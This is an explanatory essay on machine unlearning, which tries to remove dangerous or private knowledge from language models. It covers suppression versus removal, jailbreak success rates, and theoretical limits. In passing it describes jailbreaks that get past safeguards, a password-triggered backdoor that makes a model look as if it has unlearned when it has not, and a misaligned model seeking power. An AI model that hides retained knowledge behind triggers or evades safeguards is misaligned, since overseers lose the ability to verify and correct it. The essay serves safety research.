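# Removing Dangerous Knowledge from AI Models: Why No Method Is Yet Reliable Enough for High Stakes

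## What it means to remove knowledge from a model

Machine unlearning is a branch of computer science concerned with making a trained AI model lose chosen knowledge without retraining it from scratch. The target may be one person's home address, the plot of a copyrighted novel, or the laboratory methods behind a biological weapon. The field began with personal records, and much of its vocabulary still suits them better than it suits weapons knowledge. A model does not store what it has learned in anything like a file, so the name's suggestion of file deletion is misleading.

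### Why there is no record to delete

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The calculation depends on the model's weights, usually billions of numbers that start out random and change during training. A training program has the model predict each next token in a huge body of text, compares the prediction with the actual token, and shifts the weights slightly in a direction that would have improved the prediction. After enough training, the model completes "The author of the Harry Potter novels is" with "J. K. Rowling".

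The program never stored that fact as a separate entry. Every passage about Rowling slightly shifted a great many weights, and passages about other novelists, boarding schools or unrelated subjects shifted the same ones. A library catalogue keeps the fact in one row, which a clerk can find and delete. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), by a large group of computer scientists and legal scholars, starts from this difference: nobody can cleanly pick out one piece of information in a model's weights and delete it.

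Researchers have some idea of where facts sit in a model. A model processes text through a stack of layers. Each has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes years of probing and editing experiments as strong evidence that models store facts in the feed-forward parts. But Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found that two open models of about 8 billion weights had to process the subject's name in several layers to recall most facts, often with gaps between those layers. They gave the models prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and, in layers they suspected were idle, swapped in the intermediate numbers from a prompt about Bill Gates. If the answer stayed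 "German", the model did not need those layers. Most facts also had at least one backup set of layers, deeper and longer, that could produce the same answer, so an edit that disables the usual set may leave a backup working.

However, *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) found individual feed-forward neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that each respond to one person or place. Reversing and amplifying the output of the "Obama" neuron cut the model's recall score for facts about Barack Obama from 1.0 to 0.12 but barely changed its score for Donald Trump. Of the 200 neurons tested this way, 131 had a similarly selective effect. Results were weaker in other model families.

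These neurons probably don't store facts the way rows in a catalogue do. Yona and colleagues describe them as access points to facts, and *Darkness Visible* (2026) gives a reason for caution about any neuron that seems to hold a fact. It re-examined "knowledge neurons" of the kind that earlier work had identified, and found that largely the same neurons turned up for nearly every prompt, whatever the fact. Switching them off made the right answer more likely, by 8 percentage points on average. The paper compares them to a highway sign, which can be changed to send traffic elsewhere even though it never contained the destination.

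### Retraining as the yardstick

Because there is no record to delete, researchers define success by comparison with a model that never had the data. The training data $D$ is divided into the forget set $D_f$, whose effect should be removed, and the retain set $D_r = D \setminus D_f$, whose effect should stay. If $A$ is the training procedure, the existing model has weights $A(D)$, and retraining from scratch means discarding that model and computing $A(D_r)$. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, call unlearning exact if the weights it produces follow the same probability distribution as $A(D_r)$. The definition compares distributions because training involves random choices, such as the order of the documents, so two runs on identical data produce different weights. Matching the retrained model's answers on some list of questions is not enough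 to meet this definition.

The main obstacle to retraining is the computing time it takes. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, put the training of Llama 2 7B, the smallest model in a family that Meta released that year, at more than 184,000 hours on a graphics processor, or 21 years on a single chip. Their attempt to make the model forget the Harry Potter books took about one hour. Developers might also face many removal requests. According to Lehigh University's *New cybersecurity thinking, and a few well-placed calculations*, Google had received over a quarter of a million "right to be forgotten" requests by July 2015. Those concerned search results, not models, but they give an idea of how often people ask. A developer could retrain once for a whole batch of requests, as Bogen and colleagues note, but would still have to retrain repeatedly.

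So most unlearning methods for language models instead use fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a small amount of data. This pushes the model's predictions away from the forget set and is meant to keep its performance on the retain set steady.

The yardstick also has a weakness, which is that somebody has to say what belongs in the forget set. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. The training data held no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but the model can still draw a recognisable one because people had licensed personal photographs taken at places like Disney World. For a skill such as designing a toxic molecule, the boundary is far harder to draw, since the model may have learned the skill from thousands of documents that each look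 harmless. Xu and colleagues also point out that the records behind a fact or capability may be unknown.

Work on dangerous capabilities therefore uses the terms "forget set" and "retain set" more loosely. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) treats the forget set as a curated collection of examples that show the unwanted capability, and the retain set as a collection of examples that show the wanted ones. Neither has to be part of the original training data. This makes the problem workable, but deleting everything in the forget set no longer guarantees much about whether the model still has the capability.

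### Removal and suppression

Suppose two models both reply that they do not know who wrote the Harry Potter novels. Developers trained the first on text that included who wrote the books, then fine-tuned it to give that reply. They trained the second from scratch on text with no trace of the author. Removal would leave a model like the second, with the knowledge not in its weights in any form that someone could recover. In the first model, the knowledge is only suppressed, meaning that it is still in the weights but the model does not normally output it. Someone who sees only the replies cannot tell which model is which.

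A model that only suppresses knowledge can seem to lack it. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), a Llama 2 chat model with a simple guardrail around it answered a prompt about Hagrid's magical creatures with "I don't think I've ever heard of that before". Eldan and Russinovich did change the weights, and their model completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "a talking cat and a dragon", which looks even more like ignorance. But *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) easily drew out facts about the books by asking that model questions in Russian, so the knowledge had not been fully removed.

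Researchers can also produce the effect on purpose, using unlearning algorithms. *Seamless Deception* (2026) illustrates this with a harmless example. The question "Who is Einstein?" goes into the forget set, and the same question with a secret password in front goes into the retain set. The trained model then fails the plain question but answers the one with the password. An ordinary test of the plain question would count this as successful unlearning, although the model still has the knowledge and anyone with the password can retrieve it.

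Even if a model's outputs match those of a never-exposed model in every respect, that does not prove the knowledge is gone. Lee and colleagues tested this on small models of 100 million weights. They trained one on English and Korean text and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs agreed almost perfectly in both languages. When they then trained both models on Korean for up to 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster, which showed that its weights had kept something its outputs no longer revealed. The experiment was too small to show how much a large model would keep.

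*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a middle level between suppression and what it calls true forgetting, where the knowledge is weaker inside the network but partly recoverable. True forgetting means that the model is equivalent, both internally and in its outputs, to one trained without the forget set. None of the families of methods the paper reviews achieves this. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a weaker standard, counting knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, even if light fine-tuning can restore some of it. That definition is sensible for some purposes, but whether it is good enough depends on what an attacker can do to the model.

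### What an attacker can do

The weakest attacker is a customer who can only send prompts to a company's service and read the replies. This attacker can still rephrase a request, translate it, split it into innocent-looking parts, or run software that searches for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to output what its developers trained it to withhold. But the company sees the traffic and can close the account.

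Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through the service. The customer uploads examples, the company runs the training on its own machines, and the customer can then use the altered copy without seeing its weights. An attacker with this access can change the model, within any limits the company sets on the examples. For this case, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the company could apply unlearning after the fine-tuning and before the altered model goes into use.

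An attacker who holds the weights has no such limits. The weights may have leaked, or the developer may have released an open-weight model, which anyone can download and change. The attacker can fine-tune the model for as long as money lasts, inspect its inner workings, alter individual weights and retry after every failure, with nobody watching. The developer cannot take the copy back. Shankar and colleagues observe that most published evaluations of unlearning assume an attacker who can only ask questions, so a good score is little evidence that a method would withstand an attacker who has the weights.

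Companies already use refusal training and filters to prevent misuse, but neither removes knowledge from a model. Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Li and colleagues described it in 2024 as the primary safeguard against misuse. It leaves the underlying capabilities intact, as Lee and colleagues point out, so a jailbreak or some fine-tuning can bring them back. Filters are separate programs that block suspicious prompts before they reach the model or check its replies before they reach the user. Someone who holds the weights can run the model without them. Li and colleagues argue that unlearning should hold even after a jailbreak succeeds, because the model would have nothing dangerous left to output. Only removing the knowledge would fully provide that protection. Bogen and colleagues note that most methods now called "unlearning" in generative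 AI aim to suppress outputs, which makes them more like the older safeguards than the name suggests.

### From single records to whole subjects

The earliest work on unlearning was meant to estimate a classifier's accuracy, not to improve safety or privacy. In 2000, Cauwenberghs and Poggio's *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning* studied a kind of classifier that separates two groups of examples with the widest possible margin. It presented a way to add training examples one at a time and update the solution exactly. The same procedure could be reversed to remove an example, leaving the solution that training without it would have given. The paper called this "decremental unlearning" and used it to estimate accuracy by removing each example in turn and checking whether the classifier still got it right.

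*Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, by Cao and Yang, gave the field its name in 2015 and a broader purpose. People might want a system to forget private data, false data planted by an attacker, or noise. For example, a member of their laboratory kept getting news about the quiz show "Jeopardy!" on his phone after he had deleted a search for it that a friend had made on his laptop. Cao and Yang rewrote learning algorithms so that the model depends on the data only through a small number of sums. To forget an example, the system subtracts its contribution from each sum and recomputes the model. For one malware detector, this took less than a second, while retraining took over a day.

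This trick does not work for large neural networks. Each adjustment in training depends on the weights left by all the earlier ones, so nobody can simply subtract one document's contribution. Data cannot be deleted exactly from networks trained this way without a lot of computation, as *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) points out. Researchers who wanted to honour Europe's legal right to erasure still kept working on ways to remove individual records, mostly from classifiers, which output labels such as "cat" or "dog".

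Work on language models changed what researchers tried to remove. Eldan and Russinovich wanted a model to forget the whole fictional world of Harry Potter. They saw that running the training in reverse on the books would not work, because predicting most of the words in them requires only English and no knowledge of Harry Potter. For example, when Harry says "Hello. My name is Harry", penalising the model for predicting the last word mostly damages its ability to use the phrase "my name is". They instead trained the model towards the words that a model never trained on the books might have predicted. Since they had no such model, they had to estimate those words.

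In 2024 Li and colleagues extended unlearning from fiction to the science behind biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They wrote WMDP, a test of 4,157 multiple-choice questions, to measure how much of this knowledge a model has, and proposed using unlearning to lower the score while preserving general knowledge of biology and computer science. Nobody can list every document that taught a model a subject like this, and ordinary research contains both knowledge that should be removed and knowledge that should stay.

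## The case for complete removal when a leak would be catastrophic

For most unwanted knowledge, suppression is good enough. If a developer stops a model from reciting a novel and one user in ten thousand still gets a chapter out of it, little harm follows. The argument for complete removal concerns knowledge so dangerous that even rare leaks matter:

1. Some knowledge could help someone kill a great many people, or expose a private person in a way that nobody can undo.
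2. Safeguards that leave the knowledge in the model and only withhold it sometimes fail.
3. For knowledge this dangerous, one failure may be enough.
4. Anyone who gets hold of the weights can attack them as often as they like.
5. So the knowledge should not be in the weights at all.

The four premises don't establish that removal is possible, and someone could accept them all and still think its drawbacks are too great. The argument has a security version and a privacy version, which face different objections.

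### Isn't it on the web anyway?

The security case for removal concerns knowledge about things like pathogens and cyberattacks. Models learned most of it from public text, which a determined person could presumably find too. But a beginner lacks the skill to find the right documents, judge them and fit them together, and a model can do much of that work.

Researchers can measure what a model adds to public information by giving everyone the internet and only some people a model. In one such test, described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), people without a scientific background wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading models as for those with only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access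 to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. On one set of virology questions, their average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277. So a model's knowledge can be dangerous even when the same information is public.

Answering questions in writing is still much easier than producing a working pathogen. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) judged the existing studies to be at an early stage and often speculative. Some laboratory evidence now exists, and it is much less dramatic than the test scores. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to spend eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The novices had goals but no protocols, and the models ran without the usual safety filters. The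 group with models did about 1.4 times as well overall, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may not have helped at all.

One explanation for why the models didn't help novices in the lab is tacit knowledge, the know-how people get only from working at a bench. If that is the real barrier, removing facts from a model won't achieve much. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given them wrong advice. This suggests that gaps in the models' knowledge were part of what held the novices back, which weakens the tacit-knowledge objection. Models from 2026 advise more accurately, but it would take another trial to show whether novices would succeed with them.

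Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, add that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, though this is the judgement of experienced laboratory scientists and not an experimental result. In any case, the need for laboratory skills would not stop a trained biologist who is missing only some specialist knowledge.

### How small failure rates add up

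The evidence for the second premise is strong. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of malicious requests, for every system it had tested. The answers these jailbreaks extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The safeguards did improve. An expert took 10 minutes to find a jailbreak for biological requests on one system, but took more than 7 hours and had to invent a new attack on another released six months later. But in February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

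Suppose that a safeguard is far better than that and each attempt to get past it succeeds with probability $p$ = 0.1%. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

A single attempt fails with probability 0.999. A thousand attempts all fail with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. With ten thousand attempts, success is almost certain. To keep the total risk from a thousand attempts to 1%, the developer would need to reduce each attempt's chance of success to about one in 100,000.

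Real attempts are not independent, though. If a thousand people paste in the same prompt, that is closer to one attempt than a thousand, because whatever defeats the prompt once will probably defeat it again. If all the attempts succeed or fail together, the chance of a success stays at 0.1%. But attackers also learn from their failures and share what works. Once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, the next person's chance of success may be close to 100% until the company fixes the hole. The 63% is therefore only an illustration of why a failure rate per attempt means little without some idea of how many attempts there will be and how they are related.

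Rate limits and monitoring mostly work by cutting the number of attempts. If a company closes an account after 20 suspicious requests, the same formula gives the account's owner about a 2% chance of success. Someone who can open 50 accounts is back to a thousand attempts, so the limit depends on identity checks that stop people from doing this. With monitoring, the company can also see which attacks succeed and then lower $p$ for everyone who tries later.

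### Would several layers be enough?

If these measures work well together, perhaps developers don't need to change the weights. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to show in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below some threshold. Their hypothetical developer trains the model to refuse, filters prompts and replies, checks identities, bans accounts, pays for reported jailbreaks and fixes vulnerabilities every 24 hours.

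They treat all of this as a way of costing the attacker time. Suppose that a novice with an unprotected model would make $Q$ dangerous requests a day. Then $r$ requests take $r/Q$ days. Safeguards add $E(r)$ days of looking for ways around them, so

$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right),$$

where $p_{\text{pre}}$ and $p_{\text{post}}$ are the chances of causing the harm without and with safeguards, after the time in brackets. The attacker reaches the same chance of success, only later, and many will have given up by then. To estimate the overall risk, the developer averages over how long people are likely to keep trying, then multiplies by the expected number of attempts and the damage from each success.

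Clymer and colleagues also simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes every safeguard useless. With their illustrative numbers, the yearly risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still had weeks or months of work to do. A developer who responded within one month would be in time. The researchers describe the simulation as a toy model with very uncertain parameters.

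This challenges the third premise. If causing mass harm takes months of help, one successful jailbreak is not yet a catastrophe, and a company that notices quickly can still prevent the harm. I find no comparable answer for harms that need only a few requests, as when an expert is stuck on one step and may need only one good answer. Clymer and colleagues accept that their argument is hard to make in such cases.

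The layers also work only while the company runs the model. They don't protect a stolen copy or an open-weight model, which, as UK AISI points out, the developer cannot patch. In the formula, the attacker chooses $n$ and the developer can no longer lower $p$. The fourth premise is therefore the best reason to remove the knowledge completely.

Open-weight models are also not far behind closed ones. In mid-2026, UK AISI found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. UK AISI therefore argues only that strong defences on the leading systems give people time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. Removing knowledge from one company's model would likewise give only temporary protection if other developers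 release models that still have it.

### People who need the knowledge

A virologist designing a vaccine needs much of the same knowledge as an attacker, and someone fixing a security hole has to understand how to exploit it. Removing that knowledge for everyone would also deny it to them. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the ideal as restricting dangerous abilities precisely, letting trusted users keep them, and leaving the model's other abilities unharmed.

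One reply is to offer different versions to different people. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers of access based on the tool's risk and whether the user has a legitimate purpose. OpenAI took a similar approach with its Astra model in September 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company planned to release the model broadly but at first limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers.

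If the public version of a model truly lacked the dangerous knowledge, a jailbreak could not extract it, and vetted researchers could still use the full version. But the full version's weights would be a target for theft. Separate versions reduce the number of places the knowledge can leak from, perhaps by a lot, but not to zero.

They also work only if the dangerous knowledge can be separated from the rest. Anthropic warns that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them. If so, the public version will either keep some dangerous abilities or get worse at ordinary biology.

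### What a model could work out again

Even perfect removal only affects what a model remembers. Fabien Roger (2024) argued for removal with this limit in mind in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*. In earlier experiments, Roger and Aghyad Deeb had found that existing methods left most of the target information in place. Roger worries both about people misusing a model and about a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, trying to seize power. A misaligned model that knew no biology would struggle to threaten people with a biological weapon.

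Roger thinks some information is very hard to rediscover from scratch, including biology (especially virology) and most facts about the model's own situation, such as who runs the company that built it. This seems right, since people learned these things from experiments and events, which thinking cannot replace.

A capable model could probably work out other dangerous knowledge given enough time. Roger's examples are known types of software vulnerability, persuasion strategies, jailbreaks, and ways a misaligned model might gain power. Roger would still remove this knowledge from most models, except those that do defensive work on the same problems. Models do much of their reasoning in written steps, so a model that had to reinvent an attack would probably leave written evidence that even basic monitoring could detect.

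Removal cannot keep hacking skills available to students doing practice exercises while denying them to criminals, because nothing in the model's weights distinguishes the two uses. It also cannot stop a model from rediscovering forbidden information or learning it from a prompt. Roger expects this problem to grow as models become more capable. On this view, removal is useful during a critical period when AI is becoming both very dangerous and very useful, but it would not protect against a radically superintelligent system.

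Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, show why even retraining from scratch would not solve the problem. Suppose a developer removes all knowledge of tigers from a model. The model still has the concepts of cats, stripes and size, which it needs for reasoning about other animals. A user can define a new word as "a big striped cat", and the model can then reason about tigers under that name. Removing the concept of stripes as well would damage the model's knowledge of zebras. A model trained on data that never mentioned tigers would behave the same way, so no unlearning method could do better. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will need content filters whatever they do to the weights.

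How much this matters depends on who or what supplies the missing information. A beginner often can't describe what the model lacks, and would need the model less if they could. An expert might be able to supply it in a sentence. A model with web access might look it up on its own, which strengthens the earlier objection about public information.

Cryptography now provides real examples of models deriving dangerous knowledge. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two new attacks that the company's researchers had found using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

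On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and are keeping their methods secret.

A developer probably could not have prevented this with any forget set. Deleting every paper on known attacks would not stop a model from finding a new one, and a model that knew too little mathematics to find it would be useless for many other tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI announced other measures. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and began adding safeguards against help with new attacks. They are also moving their own systems to newer standards that do not share the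 weaknesses, with a target of the first half of 2027. Knowing how to break an algorithm does much less harm once everyone has replaced it, but biological threats have no equivalent remedy because nobody can replace the human immune system.

Mathematics is probably the worst case for removal, because a model can do it without a laboratory. Virology knowledge should stay removed for longer, for the reason behind Roger's list, but not necessarily forever. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, warn that a model might rebuild a lost ability by recombining harmless knowledge it kept. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, describe another route, since AI agents that write software could help people build or modify specialised biological AI tools, including ones that developers had restricted.

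### The privacy case

Suppose a woman has moved to escape a violent former partner, and a model has learned her new address from a leaked customer database. If the model reveals it, the harm falls on one person rather than millions, but for her it may be just as irreversible, because she can't make someone forget where she lives the way she can change a leaked password.

Several of the objections to the security case are much weaker when the information is a person's address. Using an address takes no laboratory skill, and few strangers have a good reason to ask a chatbot for it. Slowing the attacker down helps less, because one correct answer is enough to do the harm. Public availability still matters, because removing the address from the model does little to protect that person if it is also on an open website. But the website may take the page down, and then the model could be the easiest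 place left to find it.

The calculation for repeated attempts also applies across people. If a model holds private details of a thousand people, and one attempt against each has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one person is exposed is again about 63%. The company may consider 0.1% a very low failure rate, but that average doesn't reduce the harm to a person whose address gets out.

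Rediscovery is also less of a threat, since a model cannot deduce a street number from general knowledge. However, it can deduce one from related facts it retains. If unlearning removes the woman's address but leaves her bakery's location and the fact that she lives above it, the model can combine the two to recover the address. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) is a benchmark built around such inferences. One of its rules covers chains, where A leads to B and B leads to C. Another covers identity, where a fact survives under an alias after the model has lost it under the person's usual name.

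Barez and colleagues call privacy the most viable use of unlearning because the targets are specific, identifiable records rather than a broad ability. But they note that the available checks can only estimate how likely it is that a record is gone, while the law tends to treat deletion as either done or not done.

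## What theory says can and cannot be guaranteed

A test can show that an unlearned model withstood the attacks somebody tried. A mathematical proof could also cover attacks nobody has thought of, which matters when misuse could be catastrophic. Existing proofs put an upper bound on how much a specified set of training records still affects the weights, but they don't guarantee that the model lacks dangerous knowledge. Most of them also apply only to models far simpler than a language model.

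### Exact unlearning with sharded training

Exact unlearning must give the same distribution of weights as retraining from scratch. Retraining takes so much compute that Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, still use the retrained model only as a reference for evaluation. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, meet the definition with less compute by arranging training so that each record affects only a small part of the system.

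For example, a shop with 1,000 customer records might want to predict which customers will come back. It splits the records into five shards of 200, trains a separate model on each shard, and combines their predictions by vote. It also divides each shard into four slices of 50. Each model trains on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on until it has trained on all four. The shop saves a copy of the model's weights before adding each new slice.

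Now a customer whose record is in the third slice of the second shard asks for deletion. Four of the models never saw the record, so the shop leaves them alone. For the remaining model, it loads the copy saved before the third slice and repeats the last two stages without the record. If each stage makes four passes over its data, the shop has to process 4 × 149 + 4 × 199 = 1,392 records. Retraining a single ordinary model with ten passes over the other 999 records would mean processing 9,990, about seven times as many. (The initial training costs the same either way, at 10,000.)

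The result is exact because every set of weights still in use comes from training that did not include the deleted record. This argument holds for both neural networks and simpler models. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues retrained 4.63 times faster than from scratch on a dataset of purchases and 2.45 times faster on images of house numbers, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, retraining was only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell by over 19 points because each model had too little data to learn from. Starting from an already trained model reduced that loss to about two points.

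A developer has to choose this design before training starts. Bogen and colleagues note that nobody can convert an existing model such as Llama 3 405B. The method also saves little retraining when the unwanted material is spread across many shards. A few thousand papers about a virus, unlike a single customer's record, would probably end up in every shard, so the developer would have to retrain every model.

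### The approximate guarantee

Approximate unlearning allows a small, measured difference from retraining. As before, $D$ is the training data, $D_f$ the forget set, $D_r$ the retain set and $A$ the training procedure. Let $U$ stand for the weights that an unlearning algorithm produces when it receives the trained model $A(D)$, the forget set and the training data. In the definition that Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, take from earlier work, the algorithm achieves $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for every dataset, every forget set and every set $R$ of possible weights,

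$$\Pr[A(D_r) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[U \in R] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[U \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D_r) \in R] + \delta.$$

The probabilities come from the randomness in training and unlearning. $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the probability of an outcome under retraining and its probability under unlearning, and $\delta$ is a small extra allowance, such as one in 100,000. If both are zero, unlearning is exact. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, then $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.105, so when retraining lands in $R$ 20% of the time, unlearning does so between roughly 18% and 22% of the time. Large values of $\varepsilon$ guarantee very little. At $\varepsilon = 5$, the ratio can reach about 148, so an outcome with a 0.5% chance under retraining could have a 74% chance under unlearning.

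This guarantee is strong because it holds for every set $R$. For example, $R$ could be all the weights from which a particular attack recovers a deleted address. If the attack works on 1% of retrained models, then at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it works on at most about 1.1% of unlearned ones, plus $\delta$. The bound also covers attackers who download the weights and fine-tune them, because everything they do starts from those weights. No benchmark score offers comparable protection. Bourtoule and colleagues still wanted a stronger guarantee for deletion requests, because approximate methods leave a small trace of the record and hide it with noise.

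### Why convexity matters

Early proofs of approximate unlearning relied on a convex loss. The loss is the measure of error that training reduces, and a convex loss is shaped like a bowl when plotted against the weights. A strongly convex loss has a single lowest point, and good training ends close to it. Deleting one record changes the bowl and moves its lowest point only slightly, and the bowl's curvature can be used to predict where that point will go.

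*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019) describes a method for deleting a training record's influence from a linear classifier. The method takes one Newton step, a standard calculation that uses the curvature of the loss to move towards its new minimum. A proof bounds the remaining error. Since even a small error could reveal the deleted record, the method also adds a random term to the loss to mask the error.

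A language model's loss has many minima. Training without a certain document might have led to a different minimum, and the curvature around the current weights can't show whether it would have. The full table of curvatures is also enormous, with an entry for every pair of weights, or about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries for a model with 7 billion weights, so methods for larger models have to approximate it.

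*SoK* (2026), an overview of the field, describes non-convexity as a key barrier and lists several attempts to get past it, most of which replace convexity with some other condition. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) says its proofs should extend to some non-convex losses if deletion leaves the model in the same valley and that valley is bowl-shaped, but someone would still have to check whether transformers, the networks behind current language models, meet these conditions. *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) still covers only convex losses.

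*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption. Its method fine-tunes the model on the retain set only. In one version, it first shrinks the weights if their overall size exceeds a limit, then limits the size of every update and adds random noise to it. None of these steps uses the forget set, so they can only blur whatever trace it left. With enough noise, the inequality holds whatever the shape of the loss.

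The difficulty is the amount of noise required. A developer could add it all at once, but under Koloskova and colleagues' formula, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta$ = 1/100,000 would require noise on each weight nearly ten times as large as the maximum length allowed for the whole weight vector, which would wreck the model. Spreading the noise over many steps gives fine-tuning a chance to repair the damage, and this method outperformed existing baselines in their experiments.

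Proofs no longer need convexity, but the guarantee would hold even if the noise left a language model useless. Whether it does would have to be tested experimentally. Koloskova and colleagues mainly compare their result with the same noisy procedure applied to a model that never saw the forget set, rather than with ordinary retraining. That is fine for privacy, but both models could be much worse than a normally retrained one.

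### Why the order of training matters

*Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (2023) proves that, even for some convex losses, algorithms that keep no side information from training can handle only a limited number of deletions. Many methods for language models use even less information and have no proven guarantee. They take the finished model and use only the forget set to decide how to change its weights. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) calls these methods local and argues that they cannot reliably match retraining.

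Retrain equivalence is an easier target than the exact definition because it requires only that the unlearned model's predictions on a set of test inputs be close, on average, to those of a retrained model. But developers train language models in stages, for example on general text, then instructions, then safety, and each stage starts from the previous stage's weights. Two models can therefore see the same data in a different order and end up with different weights.

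Yu and colleagues prove what happens next for linear regression with more weights than the data can pin down. One model trains on dataset A and then B, the other on B and then A. Both then unlearn the same forget set by gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that most increases the error on that set. Write $\Delta_t$ for the difference between the two models' weights after $t$ steps, $X$ for the table of inputs in the forget set, $k$ for the number of those inputs, $\eta$ for the step size and $I$ for the identity matrix, which leaves a list of weights unchanged. Then

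$$\Delta_t = \left(I + \frac{2\eta}{k} X^{\top} X\right)\Delta_{t-1}.$$

The answers in the forget set cancel out because both models are unlearning the same ones. The remaining term multiplies the difference between the models at every step, in all the directions that the forget set's inputs cover. With a single weight, a single input equal to 1 and $\eta = 0.05$, the multiplier is 1.1. Two models that start 0.1 apart are 0.26 apart after 10 steps and almost 12 apart after 50. Eventually they are too far apart for both to be close to the same retrained model, so unlearning has failed for at least one of them.

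Gradient ascent would still fail if each model had its own target to reflect the order of its retraining, because the two targets stay a fixed distance apart while the unlearned models keep moving away from each other. The theorem is more open to the objection that it applies only after enough steps, since developers already know to stop gradient ascent early because running it for too long ruins a model.

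The language model experiments address this objection. Yu and colleagues took five Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 14 billion weights and fine-tuned each on four datasets: general instructions, facts about invented authors, school mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. They made four versions of each model, training on the refusals first, second, third or last and keeping the other three datasets in the same order. Then they made every version unlearn the refusals, using gradient ascent and two gentler local methods, NPO and SimNPO. The refusals were only a convenient test case; nobody would want a real model to lose them. Without the refusals, all four versions of a model have the same training recipe, so they share one target.

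The versions diverged within a few steps. In some models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics scores differed by over 20% between training orders. In nearly every case, models forgot the refusals most slowly when they had learned them last. For Llama 3.1 8B under gradient ascent, the average log-probability of the refusals fell by 14.9 when the model had learned them first but only 2.9 when it had learned them last. Some versions of the smaller Llama models diverged even though their predictions were almost identical before unlearning, so testing a model beforehand may not reveal how it will respond.

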